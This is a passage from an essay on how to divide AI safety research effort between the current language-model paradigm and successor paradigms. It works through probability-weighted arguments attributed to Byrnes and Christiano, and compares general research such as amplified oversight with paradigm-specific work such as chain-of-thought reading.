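Byrnes and most of the field therefore disagree about more than p. Someone who agreed with him that p was low could still sensibly work on language models if they expected several years of warning and thought much of that work would transfer to the successor. Byrnes expects almost no warning and little transfer, and either belief alone would justify starting work on the successor now.

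Christiano's point about timing, however, favors more work on the current paradigm. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and the chance that dangerous AI comes from the current paradigm is 90% if it arrives early and 50% if it arrives late. The average is 70%. If work counts ten times as much in the early case, the weighted chance is (10 × 0.9 + 0.5)/11, or 86%. With logarithmic returns, the best share of work to spend on the current paradigm also rises from 70% to 86%.

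Christiano also put a limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing which paradigm will matter. If the likeliest paradigm has probability p, knowing the answer in advance would make the next hour of work on it at most 1/p times as valuable, or 1.43 times if p is 0.7. For someone working on a successor with a 30% chance, the factor is 3.3.

If Byrnes's figure of 95% is about right, the field's present division of effort makes sense under logarithmic returns only if p is about 0.95. The required p falls to 0.81 with square-root returns, and to 0.76 with logarithmic returns and 20% transfer. A researcher who thinks p is 0.7 and expects little transfer or warning should conclude that successor paradigms get too little attention.

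Research that would help under any paradigm avoids much of this problem. Suppose it is g times as useful under each paradigm as work designed for that paradigm. With p at 0.7, spending everything on general research beats the best split between specialised projects if g is above 0.54 with logarithmic returns, or 0.58 with square-root returns. Amplified oversight and limits on what AI agents can access could plausibly reach these thresholds. Better ways of reading a chain of thought could not, because they would be almost useless for a system that doesn't write one.
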